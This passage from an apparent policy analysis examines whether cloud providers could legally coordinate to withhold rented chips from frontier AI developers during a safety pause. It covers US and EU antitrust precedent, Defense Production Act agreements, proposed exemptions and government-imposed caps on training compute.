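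If providers agreed to rent the chips to anyone except frontier developers, the agreement would look more like a group boycott, in which companies jointly refuse to deal with a particular target. In Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores (1959), a small appliance shop alleged that a department store next door had persuaded manufacturers and distributors not to supply it. The Supreme Court treated such a boycott as illegal per se, even though customers could buy from many other shops.

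The Court later narrowed that rule. Under Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985), per se treatment is most likely when the boycotters have market power or control something the target needs to compete, and when the boycott has no plausible efficiency benefit. OpenAI needs large clusters of chips to compete. The risk of per se treatment would be greatest if Google and SpaceX joined, because they would be cutting off a competitor. Oracle and CoreWeave do not compete with OpenAI in frontier models, so an agreement between those two would be more likely to be judged under the rule of reason.

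Even then, the providers might not be able to argue that withholding made the world safer. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession.

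The Court applied the same reasoning to a joint refusal to supply in FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986). Dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers would use them to deny necessary treatment, and the Court rejected this defence too. The case is close to coordinated withholding of compute, since suppliers jointly held something back because they thought the customer would misuse it.

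Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses, and each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole sum. If the agreement forced OpenAI to pay $1 an hour more for each of 50,000 chips over six months, it would lose $219 million and could recover $657 million, more than the two providers in the example thought withholding was worth.

Ordinary subscribers might sue as well. *AI users sue Microsoft in antitrust class action over OpenAI deal* (Scarcella, 2025) describes a claim that Microsoft used its exclusive cloud contract to restrict OpenAI's supply of computing, which raised the price of ChatGPT. The subscribers' complaint, *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation* (2025), calls Microsoft a direct competitor of OpenAI and alleges that ChatGPT cost 100 to 200 times as much per token as competing services during a price war that February. These are only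 allegations, and they concern one supplier's contract with its customer. Subscribers would have a simpler case against an agreement among several suppliers.

### From developers to providers

Legal writers have mostly considered agreements among developers. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examined the scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and similar ones. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models too. Work resumes once the danger has been investigated and the developers have met agreed safety thresholds.

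Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. The table shows Felstead's assessment next to the closest equivalent for providers.

| Version | Risk for developers | Equivalent for providers |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing under public pressure | Little, because nobody has agreed to anything | Little, if each provider decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | Considerable, since a court may see a per se illegal limit on output | At least as great, because the agreement also shuts out customers |
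| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work | Similar, with a weaker justification |
| Pausing required by law | None | None |

The reasoning about what counts as an agreement applies equally to providers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a later analysis for the legal website Lawfare, adds that commitments, notification, verification and consequences for defectors make a pause work but also help to prove an agreement. The monitoring and penalties that would stop providers cheating would likewise give a plaintiff excellent evidence of an agreement.

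The arguments for an agreement between developers to pause apply less well to providers withholding capacity together. The providers would be limiting a company that has not agreed to anything and whose models may have passed every test, whereas developers in a joint pause limit their own products and bear much of the resulting losses themselves.

Felstead's best argument for the version with a shared auditor draws on NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), in which the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to college football. Sports teams have to agree on common rules to have a game to sell. Cloud companies already rent out chips without agreeing on which customers to refuse, so they could hardly use this argument.

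He also suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to a joint pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the deal. Providers could make the same argument, but they would also have to show that the released chips would speed up a rival and that this would make a disaster more likely. If the rival gained only five days in a year, as in the low estimate of how released chips affect progress, a court would have little reason to make an exception.

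EU law covers more conduct, because Article 101 of the EU treaty applies to "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Companies can break it by sharing their plans and then acting alike, even if they promise nothing. EU authorities generally regard a collective boycott as a restriction "by object", so they need not prove its effects. In Wouters (2002), the EU's highest court let a professional body restrict competition for a legitimate public purpose, but in European Superleague (2023) it ruled out that defence for restrictions by object. Providers would instead have to rely on the exception for agreements that benefit consumers. The EU's top antitrust official might be hard to persuade, judging by the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

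### Asking the government first

Providers could ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter before they agreed to anything. The department can answer that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it will not state its intentions. Even if it gives the first answer, it can still sue later, and state governments and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of its answer. Felstead suggests that developers may have avoided asking about safety cooperation because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

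Formal guidance could cover more cases. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Under the old guidelines, the agencies presumed that many collaborations were lawful if the participants' combined market share was no more than 20%. The largest cloud companies' combined share would be far above that.

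A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act would give stronger protection. The president, or an official acting for the president, can invite companies to make such an agreement when national defence is under threat. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. In an emergency they may also have a defence against claims for breach of contract, which would matter to Microsoft because it is already contracted to supply OpenAI with computing.

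The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 for an agreement that helped companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. The agreement was meant to get scarce goods to people who needed them. Officials would have to argue that keeping chips from American AI companies also served national defence. The Trump administration seems unlikely to make that argument, because it wants those companies to outpace China.

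Congress could pass an exemption modeled on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects many joint research projects from per se condemnation and can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict what the participants sell, so it would not currently protect withholding. Felstead proposes amending it to cover development pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. Congress could write a similar exception for cloud providers.

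Another draft bill, from the Law Reform Institute, would protect companies that share "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. Under such a law, a provider could safely tell another about a dangerous model, but refusing to rent chips is not obviously assistance. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports legislation to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

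Even narrower requests face political difficulty. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

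Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. That may well be true of testing and sharing information about incidents, but it is less likely to be true of an agreement about which customers to refuse.

### A limit on everyone's training

A government could avoid the problem by limiting how much compute any company may use for frontier training, on rented or owned chips. Providers and developers that obeyed a legal order would not be conspiring. The limit would also cover Google's own TPUs and chips at small providers, which an agreement among large providers would miss.

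The government could cap each company's training compute at the amount it was using when the pause began. Rivals could then rent Anthropic's old chips to serve customers, but not to expand their training. Over a few weeks, this would prevent them from gaining without slowing them much. It would be a severe restriction if it lasted a year, because OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling annually. The government might therefore have to allow for growth that a company had planned before the pause.

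AI Futures Project has proposed four ways for the US government to slow frontier AI. All four would apply to every US frontier developer rather than to particular chips, but they differ in how far they would prevent rivals from benefiting when one developer pauses.

| Proposal | What a rival could do with released chips |
|---|---|
| Temporary ban on improving frontier models | Serve customers |
| Minimum shares of compute for outside customers (for example 70%) and published safety research (25%) | Use up to 5% of the added compute for anything else |
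| Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may automate AI research | Train new models, with only older AI systems to help |
| Maximum risk, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe | Anything that independent assessors judge to be within the limit |

The second proposal would still let rivals gain from a pause, because its limits are percentages. OpenAI, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, could use 87,000 for unrestricted work. If it rented another 400,000 from a pausing competitor, it could use 107,000, an increase of 23%, the same as the increase in its total compute. The gain would matter less because OpenAI would already be doing far less of this research, but only a fixed limit would eliminate it.

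Amodei's November proposals for legislation include a limit on how fast AI systems can be used to improve their successors. Reuters reported that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh. A rival could still train on released chips during the wait, but without help from its newest model.

AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down, even with little time to prepare, and that a complete temporary ban would be fairly simple to enforce. For instance, the government could require a company to use all its compute for outside customers. A limit on training alone would be harder to enforce, because auditors would have to tell training from inference at every provider the company used.

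The legal authority for such an order is less clear. The Commerce Department has restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips, but that rule applies to foreign customers, and the department might need new powers to limit training by American companies at home. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution and saw no sign in June that one was coming. The government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

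### Who would pay for withholding

If providers kept the released chips switched off, businesses and university researchers could not use them either. The usual reply is that providers could withhold the chips only from frontier developers. Banks and universities might then pay lower rents, since the highest bidders would be out of the market. But rivals could get round this version most easily, by renting the chips that banks and universities gave up when they moved to the released ones, as they could under a contract ban.

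Idle chips would do limited harm, because businesses would keep the chips they already had and miss only the fall in rents that the pause would otherwise cause. If each 1% fall in rents led customers to take another 100,000 chips, as in the earlier example, and supply stayed fixed, 400,000 released chips would lower rents by about 4%. Missing a 4% discount for a few months seems a small loss if it delays a dangerous model, but a large one if rivals would have gained only five days.

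Withholding would also strengthen companies that are already very large, because Google and SpaceX can supply their own chips while OpenAI and smaller developers such as Reflection AI depend on rented ones. Whoever decided which customers counted as frontier developers would have great power over new competitors. ProMarket warned that a security alliance among large technology companies that shared sensitive information could violate Section 1. Providers that learned to cooperate over customers might also find it easier to cooperate over prices.

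An independent body could make these decisions and keep the providers' information confidential. That would reduce the risk of collusion, but Google and SpaceX would keep their advantage unless the rules also limited how they used their own chips. A law limiting everyone's training would address this objection much better than a private agreement would.

Companies might also use safety as an excuse to restrict competition. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts asked about safety agreements for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, although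 many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition.

The sample clause requires the pausing developer to stop all its own frontier training, so a false alarm would harm the developer but not the providers. Google or SpaceX could welcome a competitor's pause as an excuse to deny chips to OpenAI while still training its own models. A government that approved coordinated withholding would therefore need to require every participating provider with a frontier model to limit its own training too.
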